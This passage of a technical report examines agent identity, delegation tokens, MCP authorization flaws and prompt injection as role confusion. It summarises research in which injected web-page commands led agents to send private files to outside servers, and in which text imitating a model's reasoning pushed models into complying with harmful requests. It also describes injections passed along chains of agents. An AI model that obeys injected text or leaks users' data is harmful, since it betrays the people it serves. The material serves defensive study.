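| Operator | Sunway Travel, which runs the agent that sends the request | A domain name or a contract |
| Client application | Sunway's booking software | An OAuth client ID |
| Running agent | The copy of that software working on Ana's trip | A short-lived certificate for one running process |
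| Agent that passed the task on | Ana's assistant, which her employer runs | A delegation record, if there is one |

The client application and the running agent are easy to confuse. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that one agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. A workload identity distinguishes these processes. Under SPIFFE, the main standard for workload identity, an issuing system examines a process and gives it a short-lived credential. The credential identifies the connected process but does not show what that process will do next.

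An OAuth client ID is less precise. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that two working groups discussed this imprecision at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, because OAuth's users have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one instance of it. In MCP, a dynamically registered client ID usually identifies one copy of an application, while a metadata document identifies the whole product.

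### What a log entry can hide

Suppose Ana finds that her Thursday meeting has disappeared. The reservation system's log has one line about it:

`14:02 user=ana action=cancel booking=812 result=ok`

Ana may have cancelled the meeting herself and forgotten. Her assistant may have misunderstood her. Sunway's agent, which had access to her calendar for the trip, may have removed a meeting that clashed with the flight. Or the booking server may have carried out Bo's request with Ana's permissions. The log line is the same in all four cases, but depending on the cause, her employer might need to correct the assistant, withdraw Sunway's access or repair the server.

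South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, warns that services often log an agent's actions exactly as if the user had performed them. A fuller entry would separate the parties:

`14:02 user=ana actor=sunway-agent run=5c1e via=ana-assistant action=cancel booking=812 result=ok`

This line identifies Sunway's agent, the specific run, and the assistant that gave the agent the task. But it is only as reliable as the identities the server had when writing it. If the server misidentifies Bo as Ana, it will still write `user=ana`.

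Agents that operate a web browser are harder to log correctly. If Ana's assistant clicks through a website where she is already logged in, the site receives much the same requests as if she had clicked herself. South considers it nearly impossible to tell the two apart. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would have such agents sign their requests. The signature identifies the company or platform behind the agent, but the site would still need other evidence of what Ana had authorised.

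### Servers that do not check the caller

Bo's request can run with Ana's permissions when a server obtains permission once and then uses it for everyone. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (March 2026) measured how often the code of MCP servers allows this. They call the problem "caller identity confusion", and it turns the server into a confused deputy.

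The researchers took 6,137 open-source servers from two existing collections, MCPCollection and MCPZoo: 2,421 in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. More than two thirds came from three online marketplaces, and 85% had about 50 GitHub stars or fewer, a rough measure of popularity. The sample therefore consists mainly of small projects.

Their software found where each server's code starts running a tool call. It followed the paths from there to sensitive operations, such as reading a file or contacting another service, and looked for an authorization check along the way. If the code had a check but might not apply it to every call, the software ran the server locally and tried the tool.

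| What the analysis found | Servers |
|---|---|
| Authorization correctly enforced at each call | 2,554 |
| Tools that run without any authorization check | 1,279 |
| Authorization obtained once, then reused for later calls | 242 |
| Checks at run time that rely on stored state or are incomplete | 1,639 |

Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 servers (46.4%) as insecure. The three insecure rows add up to more than 2,846 because a server can appear in more than one row. Another 737 servers are in neither the secure nor the insecure group, and the researchers do not explain why. Excluding those 737 servers, the insecure share is 52.7%.

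These numbers don't support the claim in the study's abstract that most MCP servers keep an authorization and then accept calls from any caller. Only 242 servers clearly fit that description. The last row may contain more, but it combines stored authorizations with checks that cover only some calls. Even if every server in both rows fit, they would make up at most 31% of the sample. The evidence on missing checks for individual tools is clearer, since 1,279 servers had tools with no check.

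The analysis also missed 7.7% of authorization checks in Python and 9.9% in the other two languages when tested against manual inspection, and a missed check can make a secure server look insecure. A server that lacks a check is not always dangerous, either. If it runs on Ana's own computer and only her assistant can reach it, it has no other caller to confuse with her. Huang and colleagues examined code and ran local tests without contacting live servers, so they could not determine how many of the 2,846 a stranger could reach.

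Popularity did not make servers safer. Of the servers with more than 1,000 stars that the researchers could classify, only about 35% were secure. The researchers also checked 87 popular MCP-related projects separately and found eight (9%) with authentication faults that could let an outsider run commands on the server. That is far below the share classed as insecure, but it covers only one severe consequence.

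Huang and colleagues blame the servers' developers more than MCP, which lets a server keep an authorization but does not specify which callers may use it. Their remedy ties the user's token, the client and the connection together when a session opens, and checks every later call against that record. Servers that follow MCP's July revision have no session to hold such a record, so they must identify the caller from each request.

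### Two sessions that accepted another caller

A developer who relies on an official SDK can inherit the same fault. Before version 1.27.2, MCP's Python SDK matched messages to sessions by session identifier alone, without checking that the request's token authenticated the same principal who had opened the session. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026), anyone who learned or guessed a session identifier could send messages in that session, whichever token the request carried.

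Authentication could therefore succeed without protecting Ana, because the server might correctly identify a request as Bo's and then handle it as part of Ana's session. The flaw affected both of the kit's HTTP connection types that keep sessions, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-52869*.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1 (high), although it rates an attack as complex. An attacker would first need a session identifier, which should be hard to guess. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) reports an estimated probability of exploitation below 1% and notes that the flaw is not on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

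Envoy AI Gateway had a similar flaw. Its developers included the authenticated caller's identity in each session identifier so that nobody else could take over the session. But according to GitLab, the gateway did not compare that identity with the current caller's when a client resumed a session. In installations that kept a default seed, outsiders could also forge session identifiers, so keeping the identifiers secret did not protect the sessions.

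Fixing both flaws required comparing callers, whereas fixing agentgateway's session flaw required comparing destinations. MITRE published the Python flaw on 15 July 2026. Software that still uses sessions still needs to compare callers.

### Impersonation and delegation

Comparing callers requires deciding who counts as the caller when Ana's assistant sends a request for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two possibilities.

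In impersonation, the assistant receives a credential that identifies Ana, and within the limits of that credential the receiver can't tell the assistant from Ana. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity, and the receiver learns that the assistant is acting for Ana. Impersonation produces the first of the two log lines above, and delegation makes the second possible.

Impersonation is convenient because a service that recognises only human users can accept the credential without changes. It can also be limited to certain actions or a short time. South still wants agents to use delegation instead, because investigators can't tell a user's decisions from an agent's under impersonation.

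RFC 8693 supports both impersonation and delegation. A client sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the user, and asks for a new token to use elsewhere. It can add an actor token, which represents the party that will act. Without an actor token, only impersonation is possible. With one, the standard lets the authorization server and its operator decide whether the new token names both parties.

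### A token passed along two agents

Suppose Ana's employer, Sunway and the airline all trust one authorization server, and that it records delegation. Ana's trip could then work as follows:

1. The authorization server gives Ana's assistant a token for Sunway. The token names Ana as the subject and the assistant as the actor.
2. The assistant sends the task and the token to Sunway's agent.
3. Sunway's agent can't use that token at the airline, because its audience is Sunway. It sends the token to the authorization server, along with a token for its own identity, and asks for one that the airline will accept.
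4. The authorization server checks both tokens and issues a new one.
5. Sunway's agent sends the new token to the airline with the booking.

The new token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed tokens. Its decoded contents might include:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "flights:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sunway-agent",
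    "act": { "sub": "ana-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field identifies Ana. The outer `act` field identifies the current actor, Sunway's agent, and the inner `act` field identifies Ana's assistant, which acted earlier. Names such as `sunway-agent` may be unique only within one issuer's records, so Jones and colleagues note that a receiver may need both the issuer and the name to identify an actor.

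| What the airline wants to know | What the token establishes |
|---|---|
| Is the token genuine and meant for this airline? | Yes, if the signature is valid and the audience matches |
| Is Sunway's agent acting for Ana? | Yes, if the airline trusts the authorization server |
| Did Sunway's agent send this request? | Not by itself, if the token works for whoever holds it |
| Did the task pass through Ana's assistant? | Only if the airline trusts the authorization server's record |
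| Did each step narrow the permissions? | No, because the token contains only the current permissions |
| Did Ana ask for this flight? | No |

The airline verifies only the authorization server's signature. Neither agent has signed the part of the record that concerns it, so the airline can't check the handover independently. An earlier token can include a `may_act` field, which names a party allowed to act for the subject. The authorization server can check this field during the exchange, but the airline may never see it.

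The standard also requires the airline to consider only the top-level fields and the current actor when it decides whether to allow the booking. Earlier actors "are informational only". The inner `act` field can therefore help an investigator after a mistake, but the airline may not refuse the booking because it distrusts Ana's assistant.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a login standard, instead requires systems to validate the whole delegation chain and to make sure that no step grants more than the previous party had. A receiver following RFC 8693 could therefore accept a request that a receiver following the proposal would have to reject, even if both agreed on every name in the chain.

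Withdrawing permission is also difficult. Jones and colleagues treat a token exchange as a single event that does not closely tie the new token to the old one, so if Ana cancels her assistant's access, the airline's token may remain valid until it expires. South calls this problem largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. A token limited to one booking could do only limited harm if the cancellation arrived late.

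The three companies would probably use different authorization servers and several kinds of token. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) observes that existing standards provide the `act` field but no consistent way to record delegated actors across token types, and no agreed way for authorization servers and receiving services to signal whether they support such records. The draft proposes a common profile, but it is one person's submission to the IETF, and its first version was due to expire on 1 November 2026.

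### Does an agent need an identity of its own?

The argument for using existing identities is that most of the problems in Ana's booking are familiar. Companies have long given programs their own credentials, and OAuth already lets a program act for a user. NIST, the US standards agency, says many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity systems for decades, and it recommends building on existing standards.

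Otsuka and colleagues disagree, arguing that extending a system designed for people won't produce one suitable for agents, because operators can copy an agent, change its instructions or restart it without memory, and because it may respond differently to the same input. A credential can't guarantee what such an agent will do. They conclude that designers must start from first principles.

Several of these points do not require a new kind of identity. Operators also copy and restart ordinary software, which is why workload identities exist. A passport doesn't guarantee its holder's behaviour either. Of the standards Otsuka and colleagues evaluated, they considered only those for workload identity ready for production. They also cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, while only 21.9% treat an agent as a principal in its own right. A shared key hides which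 program acted, whether or not that program is an agent, so these organisations could improve their records with existing methods.

The case for something new is stronger when several organisations are involved. South explains that SPIFFE relies on knowing and controlling the computers where a program runs. Ana's employer can inspect its own machines, but the airline can't inspect Sunway's. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a receiver verify a chain of several steps. Giving each agent a unique name would not fill this gap in the record of authority.

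South takes a position between the two, recommending existing standards and judging them adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one organisation while the user is present. But South also says each agent should remain distinguishable from its user. An employer could give an agent a service account with added details such as the agent's model and version, or an identity derived from the user's session. Across organisations, agents could rely on a federation of identity providers or hold their own keys.

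None of these options fully covers an agent that works for a team. If Ana and Bo share an assistant in a chat channel, they may have different permissions, and an answer to one may reveal information the other isn't permitted to see. South found no widely used protocol for this situation. Naming one of them as the user would misrepresent the other, and identifying only the assistant would not settle whose permissions apply.

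Flanagan questions whether a service always needs to identify an agent. Knowing which software sent a request does little to help a service decide whether to allow it, and the service can verify authority without knowing who granted it. An airline may need only valid authority and payment to accept a booking, while someone investigating a disputed booking may need to know exactly which run of the agent made it. The identity needed therefore depends on the decision, so one answer is unlikely to suit every service.

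Governments and standards bodies had not settled the question by late 2026. In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, opened a consultation with its paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026). It asked, for example, whether the details that identify an agent should be fixed or change with each task. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The centre has published a summary of the comments, but it is still asking for help in deciding the project's scope and whether to build a demonstration, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing agents' identities, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief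 Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

At the IETF, the OAuth group works on delegated permissions and the WIMSE group on workload identities. AIMS, a draft submitted to WIMSE, combines existing standards into a design for agents, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April that its security sections were unfinished. The San Francisco meeting also included AUDIT, an exploratory session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents.

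### The privacy cost of a complete record

A record that helps an investigator can also expose the user. The airline's token reveals that Ana's request came through Sunway and her employer's assistant. If the airline passed the task to a payment company in the same way, that company would learn about the airline's agent too. Each new receiver gets the whole history, even if it doesn't need all of it.

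The details of a task can be more sensitive than the names. Flanagan gives the example of a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a price limit and lets the traveller attend a job interview without their current employer finding out. Browsing airline websites would reveal much less. If services used the same identifier for the traveller or the agent, they could combine what each had learned.

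The authorization server may learn more than the services do, because it takes part in each exchange. OpenID Connect has the same weakness when people use it for agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) warns that identity providers could track and link an agent's activity across services. Credentials that an agent can present without contacting the provider each time would reduce this tracking.

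RFC 8693 recommends putting only the necessary data in a token, which may mean identifying the user by a pseudonym. Ana's authorization server could give the airline and a hotel different pseudonyms for her and still be able to link them for an investigation. South also suggests cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but considers them hard to combine with existing standards and regulations. For a flight, however, the airline still needs the passenger's real name.

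## Can a language model mistake who is speaking?

The airline's software can use a signed token to identify who is acting for Ana. The language model inside an agent has to infer who is speaking from a single stretch of text that mixes Ana's words with web pages, tool replies and messages from other agents. It may treat a stranger's sentence as a request from Ana even when the surrounding software has recorded the source correctly. Security researchers use the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this confusion to steer a model with text it was only supposed to read.

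### How a conversation becomes one sequence

The client software keeps Ana's conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role. The model reads a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words represented as numbers), so other software joins the messages end to end and inserts markers to show where each role begins. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes five roles with different amounts of authority.

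| Role | Example from Ana's conversation | How the model should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Her employer's standing instructions | Follow it, even over the user's wishes |
| User | Her request for a room | Follow it within the system's limits |
| Reasoning | The model's working notes | Trust it and act on its conclusions |
| Assistant | The model's earlier replies to her | Treat it as its own output |
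| Tool | The booking server's reply, or a web page | Use it as information, never as a command |

Software inserts the markers, and an ordinary program could use them to recover the role of every token without error. It could also enforce the last column. If Ana titles her meeting "Cancel everything", the booking program stores those words as a title, because its code never executes the contents of that field. A model has no such code. Its developers train it to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, but training only makes it tend to do so.

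Developers have tried to strengthen that tendency for several years. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to respect an explicit hierarchy of instructions, and Chen, Piet and colleagues introduced StruQ, which marks instructions and data as separate parts of a prompt. But Ye and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues and by Geng and colleagues, which found that moving instructions from one role to another often left the output unchanged. These tests don't show whether the model misjudged who was speaking or judged correctly and ignored the hierarchy.

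### Looking inside the model

Ye and colleagues examined the model's internal state to distinguish between these explanations. A model represents each token it processes as a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the token from that list.

Ye and colleagues trained their role probe on web text that was not written as instructions, putting each passage behind all five kinds of role marker in turn. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. In real conversations, text behind a user marker also sounds like a user, so the probe could have learned the style instead. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, the trained probe gives a probability *P*(role | *h*ₜ) for each role.

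They first applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The conversation included the model's reasoning, and they changed only the markers.

| Markers on the conversation | Average probability that the reasoning text is reasoning |
|---|---|
| Correct | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User markers on everything | 85% |

With correct markers, the user's text scored 3% and the assistant's replies 5% on the same measure, so the probe could tell the roles apart. But the reasoning text scored just as high when the markers attributed it to the user, so its style alone was enough to produce the high score.

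In the test that matters most for agents, Ye and colleagues took text that users had written in 200 real conversations and put it behind tool markers, as happens when an agent opens a web page that contains a command. In four open models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B), the probe still gave this text an average probability of 76–88% of being user text. The probability that it was tool output never exceeded 20%.

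The figures are a probe's average reading of text chosen because its style conflicts with its marker, so they don't show that models misattribute four passages in five. Nobody has measured how often such conflicts occur in an agent's ordinary work. The figures also don't fully support the paper's statement that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal representations, because the markers had some effect. In three of the models, the tool reading was at most about 5% for text with user markers and at least 9% for text with tool markers. A model might also track the true marker in a part of its internal state that this probe doesn't detect.

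A token's position matters as well as its style. Other researchers had noticed that models give less weight to system instructions as the instructions get longer. Ye and colleagues found that the probe's system reading falls steadily as tokens get further from the beginning, and that adding more system markers does not restore it. If the standing instructions from Ana's employer run to many pages, the last of them may carry less authority than the first, even though the software labels them all the same way.

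### When a misreading changes what the model does

Ye and colleagues then checked whether these readings predict behaviour. They tried 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark on six OpenAI models, which normally complied with at most 4%. When the researchers added text that imitated a model's own reasoning, the two gpt-oss models and o4-mini complied with more than 80% of the requests, and the three GPT-5 models complied with 17% to 52%.

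The added text worked because of its style rather than its argument. Absurd justifications succeeded about as often as plausible ones (60% against 63%), but the success rate fell from 61% to 10% when another model rephrased the text, keeping the argument but removing the habits of expression typical of the target model's reasoning. The probe's average estimate of the probability that the text was reasoning also fell, from 79% for the imitation to 29% for the rephrased version. The imitation scored higher than the model's real reasoning, which averaged 68%.

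A further test used an agent that summarised web pages, some of which contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same, and only the words introducing it changed. In 1,000 trials, the agent followed 2% of the commands in the group that the probe scored least like user text and 70% in the group it scored most like user text. Introductions claiming that the user had written the command made up 24% of the versions but all of the 5% that scored most like user text, so a plain statement about the source could work almost like a marker.

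However, models do not always obey text with a high user reading. In a separate test with ordinary injected commands, they obeyed at most 2% of the time, except for gpt-oss-20b, which obeyed 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to memorization, meaning that the models saw similar attacks in training and recognise them. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who found that human testers routinely reached a 100% success rate against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. That finding fits memorization, but a model could also refuse to send the file because doing so is irrelevant to summarising a page. It could do this without remembering a similar attack or correctly identifying who is speaking.

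Either way, this kind of resistance has drawbacks. A model that treats every request to send a file as suspect will treat Ana's requests that way too, so the assistant's response will depend less on her authority and more on how the model assesses her request. Similarly, if a model learns to rely less on any text that resembles reasoning, it will also rely less on its own, and its written reasoning will become a less reliable guide to what it does next.

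The four models that Ye and colleagues probed have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and OpenAI has released newer models than the six they attacked. The results identify a mechanism in those models but don't show how strong it is in the largest systems of late 2026.

### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

Many security engineers have seen a similar problem with SQL, the usual language for database queries. If a website pastes a visitor's text into a query, the database may execute part of that text. A parameterised query prevents this because the program sends the query and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as an instruction.

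The technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, named only as David C, considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. David C's December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that the fix for SQL injection works because a database handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token. Developers can train it to prefer instructions or mark which parts of its input are data, but the underlying technology still doesn't distinguish between the two. The article concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is.

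The probe results qualify this slightly. With correct markers, the roles in the gardening conversation were clearly separate inside the model, so it had learned some distinction between them. But it had also learned to recognise a role by how text sounds, which an outsider controls, so the practical conclusion is the same. Agentgateway's developers could stop arguments from spilling out of their fields because a web address has a known list of special characters to encode. A model has no such list, since any wording might work as an instruction. David C therefore warns against filters that block known phrases, and against products whose makers promise to stop prompt injection entirely.

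The article calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler at Tymshare could be fixed by giving it a separate authority for each file. David C argues that a model can't be fixed this way and that developers should limit the damage with safeguards outside the model that restrict what it can do. One suggestion, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. While Ana's assistant reads a stranger's email, it would have no more access to her calendar than the stranger has.

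The contrast with Hardy's case may be smaller than it seems. His repair removed the compiler's power to do harm by mistaking whose file it was writing, though it made the compiler no better at telling. Limiting a model's privileges has the same aim, but this is harder to do because Ana wants an assistant that reads strangers' emails and also manages her calendar.

David C's larger worry is that language models could repeat the history of SQL injection. Programmers built SQL into many websites before they understood the risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults followed only after years of break-ins. Developers are now adding language models to software just as quickly.

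### What a message between agents leaves open

None of the five roles is meant for another agent. When Ana's assistant hands her trip to Sunway's agent, Sunway's developers have to decide which role to give the task in their model's input. If they enter it as user text, all of it carries a customer's authority, even sentences that the assistant copied from a web page. If they enter it as tool output, the model should never obey it, even though the assistant handed over the task so that Sunway's agent would carry it out. Sunway's reply raises the same problem for Ana's assistant.

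Agent protocols give little help with this. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), an April survey of 18 protocols, separates communication into three layers: transport, which delivers the message; syntax, which gives it a form the receiver can parse; and semantics, which is agreement on its meaning. It finds the first two increasingly mature and the third weak. MCP and A2A can ensure that a message is well-formed JSON, but not that two agents understand the request in the same way.

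Yuan and colleagues give the example of an instruction to book a flight to Springfield. A human travel agent would ask which Springfield. Current protocols deliver the instruction intact, and every parser may read it identically, but the protocols don't require the receiving agent to ask. Whether it does depends on its model and prompt. Yuan and colleagues expect this to have hidden drawbacks, because each developer settles questions of meaning separately in prompts and custom code.

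The older agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL, from the 1990s and early 2000s, labelled each message with a performative, which states what the sender is doing by sending it, such as asking a question or making a commitment. The receiving program did not have to infer from the wording whether a sentence was a request or a report. These languages also relied on ontologies, hand-built vocabularies of everything the agents might discuss, and they proved too rigid for open-ended use. Models that understand ordinary language removed the need for the vocabularies, and most designers dropped the labels too.

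A2A keeps part of the idea. Its specification defines task states, including one for a task that the remote agent has rejected and one for a task that needs more input, so an agent can refuse or ask a question in a form that software recognises. But an agent can also mark a task as completed and explain in the text that it did not make the booking. The text has no label of its own, so if Sunway's agent writes "The hotel needs the passport number today", Ana's assistant could reasonably read the sentence as a report to pass on to her or as a request to send the number.

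### Is an attack that crosses protocols a new class?

An injected instruction can travel through several agents if the first reads it in a document and repeats it in a task for a second agent that trusts it. The security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated chains of this kind, as Antipov (2026) reported in October 2026 in *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The receiving agent may check a request from a trusted internal component less strictly than input from outside, and each component in the chain is formally doing its normal job.

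Mohiuddin calls this protocol pivoting. *Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint from May 2026, describes it as a new class of attack in which someone gains access through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and reaches capabilities that only another protocol offers. It argues that designers developed MCP, A2A and similar protocols independently, each with a security model that assumes the protocol operates alone, so defences built for one protocol miss what happens between two. The history of HTTP supports the last point, because request smuggling was also invisible to anyone who examined one server at a time.

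The preprint's three scenarios take new routes through a system, but the underlying flaws are familiar. In one, an attacker enters through MCP and exploits an A2A agent's unchecked trust, which makes the agent a confused deputy. In another, a malicious agent impersonates an honest one, which is identity confusion. The preprint describes the third as a chain of prompt injections.

The software flaws in Antipov's report don't need a new category either. The more serious one, CVE-2026-14540, was in Google's MCP Toolbox, whose HTTP client followed redirects without checking where they led. Google's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026) credits Mohiuddin with finding it and classifies it as server-side request forgery, a long-established class of flaw in which an outsider gets a server to contact addresses it should not. Google scored it 8.0 (high)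 and fixed it in version 1.5.0. On the day of publication, 31 July, neither Google nor the US agency CISA had recorded any exploitation. The other flaw, in a Rapid7 product, let someone insert data into a database-style query and scored 2.7. Each flaw is in a single product, and its developers could fix it without changing any agreement between protocols.

The term "protocol pivoting" is therefore more useful for naming a path through several systems than for explaining why an attack works. Security teams can use it as a reminder to follow a message beyond the protocol in which it arrived. The remedies Antipov draws from the findings are already recommended against prompt injection. They are to treat a model's output and other agents' messages as untrusted input and to require separate authorization for sensitive actions. A stronger case for a new class of attack would need an example that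 still succeeds when every agent in the chain follows that advice.

### How far the comparison with parser differentials holds

Role confusion outwardly resembles a parser differential. Let *s*(*t*) be the role the markers give to token *t*, and *r*(*t*) the role the probe finds most likely from the model's internal state. The software and the model disagree wherever *s*(*t*) ≠ *r*(*t*), just as two parsers disagree wherever *D*₁(*b*) ≠ *D*₂(*b*). The effect is similar too, since one component records a passage as a web page while another acts on it as Ana's request. Ye and colleagues raise the possibility of using such disagreements to detect an injection before the model writes anything. That would be a form of differential testing, but it requires access to the model's internal state, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

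This problem resembles a parser differential, but it is harder to fix. Two JSON parsers that disagree about a repeated field can both start rejecting it, which will block almost no messages that anyone needs. A gateway can't reject every web page that contains an imperative sentence, because recipes and instruction manuals are full of them. A parser also reads the same bytes the same way each time, whereas a model's reading of a sentence depends on the surrounding text and can change with the next version of the model, so testing some inputs offers little assurance about the rest.

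There may also be no correct reading to enforce, because the markers show where a passage came from but not what the model should do about it. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to deal with her email, and Bo has emailed to ask her to move Thursday's meeting to Friday. The software correctly records Bo's message as tool output, and the model correctly attributes it to Bo. Whether the assistant should move the meeting still depends on what Ana meant by "deal with", which the rules for formatting messages can't determine.

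In the boardroom booking, the checker and the executor read the same tool call differently. If a model mistakes a stranger's sentence for Ana's, the misreading happens earlier, before the tool call exists. The model then writes a clear call, and the checker and the executor read every field the same way, including `user=ana`.

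## Which designs make components agree?

Rules about message formats can make every program that handles a model's call interpret it the same way, and they can give a receiving agent more to rely on than the sender's word. They can't stop the model from mistaking a stranger's sentence for Ana's. Researchers and standards writers have proposed four designs that each provide part of what such rules can offer.

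| Design | What it removes | What it costs | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject ambiguous input | Messages that two parsers could read differently | Senders with untidy software get errors | Programs that search raw text or use different schemas |
| Read once | The executor's separate reading of the original | Checker and executor must share an object or a key | Errors made before or during the single reading |
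| Restrict the language | Messages with more than one possible structure | Agents need a new language, and complex rules go elsewhere | What the words mean |
| Carry evidence | Reliance on the sender's own account | A trusted recording service and larger messages | Events that somebody later undid |

### Rejecting ambiguous input

Ana's call for rooms 12 and 40 does no harm if the first program to receive it returns an error. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that developers of kits and frameworks reject any input that different parsers may read differently. This includes repeated field names, names that differ only in capitalization, names that contain null characters, and numbers that change when a program reads them and writes them out again.

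This advice conflicts with an old rule of internet engineering: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". The rule first appeared in a specification of the Internet Protocol, right after a note that people might interpret the specification differently. Leniency kept early networks connected while their standards were still rough. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, reconsidered the rule for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the long-term design of internet standards. They agree that software must survive faulty or hostile input, but say that tolerating input a specification didn't foresee is no longer best practice in every case.

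Their main argument is that leniency spreads. If most existing programs accept a certain error, a new program that makes the error still works, so its developer never notices. Later programs then have to accept the error too, and it becomes part of the protocol in practice. If most programs reject the error, a new program that makes it fails immediately, and its developer fixes it. Both situations are stable, and early software largely determines which one a protocol settles into. By this argument, strictness is easiest to establish while a protocol is young, and MCP is only two years old.

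Thomson and Schinazi call the strict approach "virtuous intolerance". It works only if the error reaches someone who can act on it. For example, MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires a server that finds a mismatch between a copied header and the JSON to return a specific error. If the mismatch concerns a copied argument, the client should fetch the list of tools again, in case the tool's schema has changed, and then retry. An outdated list, the most harmless cause, therefore needs no human attention.

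The objection to strictness is that it shuts out people whose software is rarely or never updated. They lose their connection when everyone else stops tolerating that software's mistakes. If there are enough of them, the protocol can split into two incompatible versions, which may be worse than the original disagreement. Thomson and Schinazi accept this risk. They report that the board's approval of their document was broad but not unanimous, because people in the standards community doubted that the advice applies everywhere.

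A strict rule can also fail because people ignore it. In BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes, the standard required routers to reset the connection after a malformed update. Many routers instead treated the affected route as withdrawn, which did less damage. A later standard adopted that practice and gave precise rules for each kind of error. Agreement therefore doesn't always require rejection. Crockford's fallback for JSON, that every parser keep the last copy of a repeated name, would also have made Ana's checker and booking program agree. But every parser would have had to comply, whereas rejection by either program is enough.

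The compatibility objection looks weaker for tool calls than it did for HTTP. Software writes the calls, and the models in the November tests put no repeated names in them, so rejecting repeated names should block very little. Rejecting unusual capitalisation could block more, since a client that capitalises a field name wrongly may have worked for years with a server that ignored letter case.

Strict parsing still leaves gaps. It doesn't help a filter that searches the raw text without decoding it. A schema also accepts fields it doesn't mention unless its author forbids them, so a checker can approve a call without considering an argument that the tool will use. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz advise developers of checkers to forbid unlisted fields in every schema they approve.

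### Reading the request once

The more thorough remedy is to parse the call only once. In the design that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz propose, one program parses Ana's call, keeps only the fields in the approved booking schema and fills in the defaults, such as the 60-minute meeting. The checker examines the resulting object in memory and the executor runs that same object, so neither goes back to the original text. If *p* is the single parser, the system executes the same *p*(*m*) that was approved.

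The design doesn't require *p* to be correct, because an error in it affects the checker and the executor in the same way. Ana might get the wrong room, but only one that her department is allowed to use. The same object should also appear in the log and in any booking confirmation prompt shown to Ana. If the model's arguments arrive in pieces, the checker has to wait for the last piece.

Inside one application, an SDK can pass the object directly from the checker to the tool. Between two machines, the object has to be turned back into text, which the executor then parses. This second parsing is harmless only if the text can be parsed in just one way, so the checker writes the approved call in canonical form. It then adds a seal, which is a code computed from the text, the call's unique ID and a secret key that the executor also holds. The executor verifies the seal before it parses anything,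 and runs the call only for that ID. It seals its reply in the same way, so that nobody can pass off one call's result as another's.

#### Canonical JSON

The canonical form they suggest is RFC 8785. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define it by a few rules. The text contains no spaces between its parts, fields appear in a fixed sorted order at every level, and each number and character has only one permitted spelling. Ana's original booking becomes:

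`{"arguments":{"day":"Thursday","room":12,"time":"10:00"},"name":"book_room"}`

A program that wrote the room as `12.0` would produce the same text. Some input is invalid and has no canonical form, such as an object with a repeated name or a number that the usual 64-bit floating-point format can't express. Rundgren and colleagues recommend sending longer numbers as text. They require a program that receives signed data to check for such invalid input, then check the application's own rules, then verify the signature, and to stop if any step fails.

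XML also had a canonical form, but SAML logins still failed. Rundgren and colleagues expect fewer problems with JSON because it is simpler and has no namespaces or default values. They are right that JSON has no defaults, but tool-call schemas do, so the single-parse design fills them in before it writes the canonical text.

The scheme also lets a sender transmit the original JSON and use the canonical text only for the signature, which allows the mistake behind several SAML flaws. Sending the canonical text instead avoids this, but that text is a single long line, which is harder for people to read.

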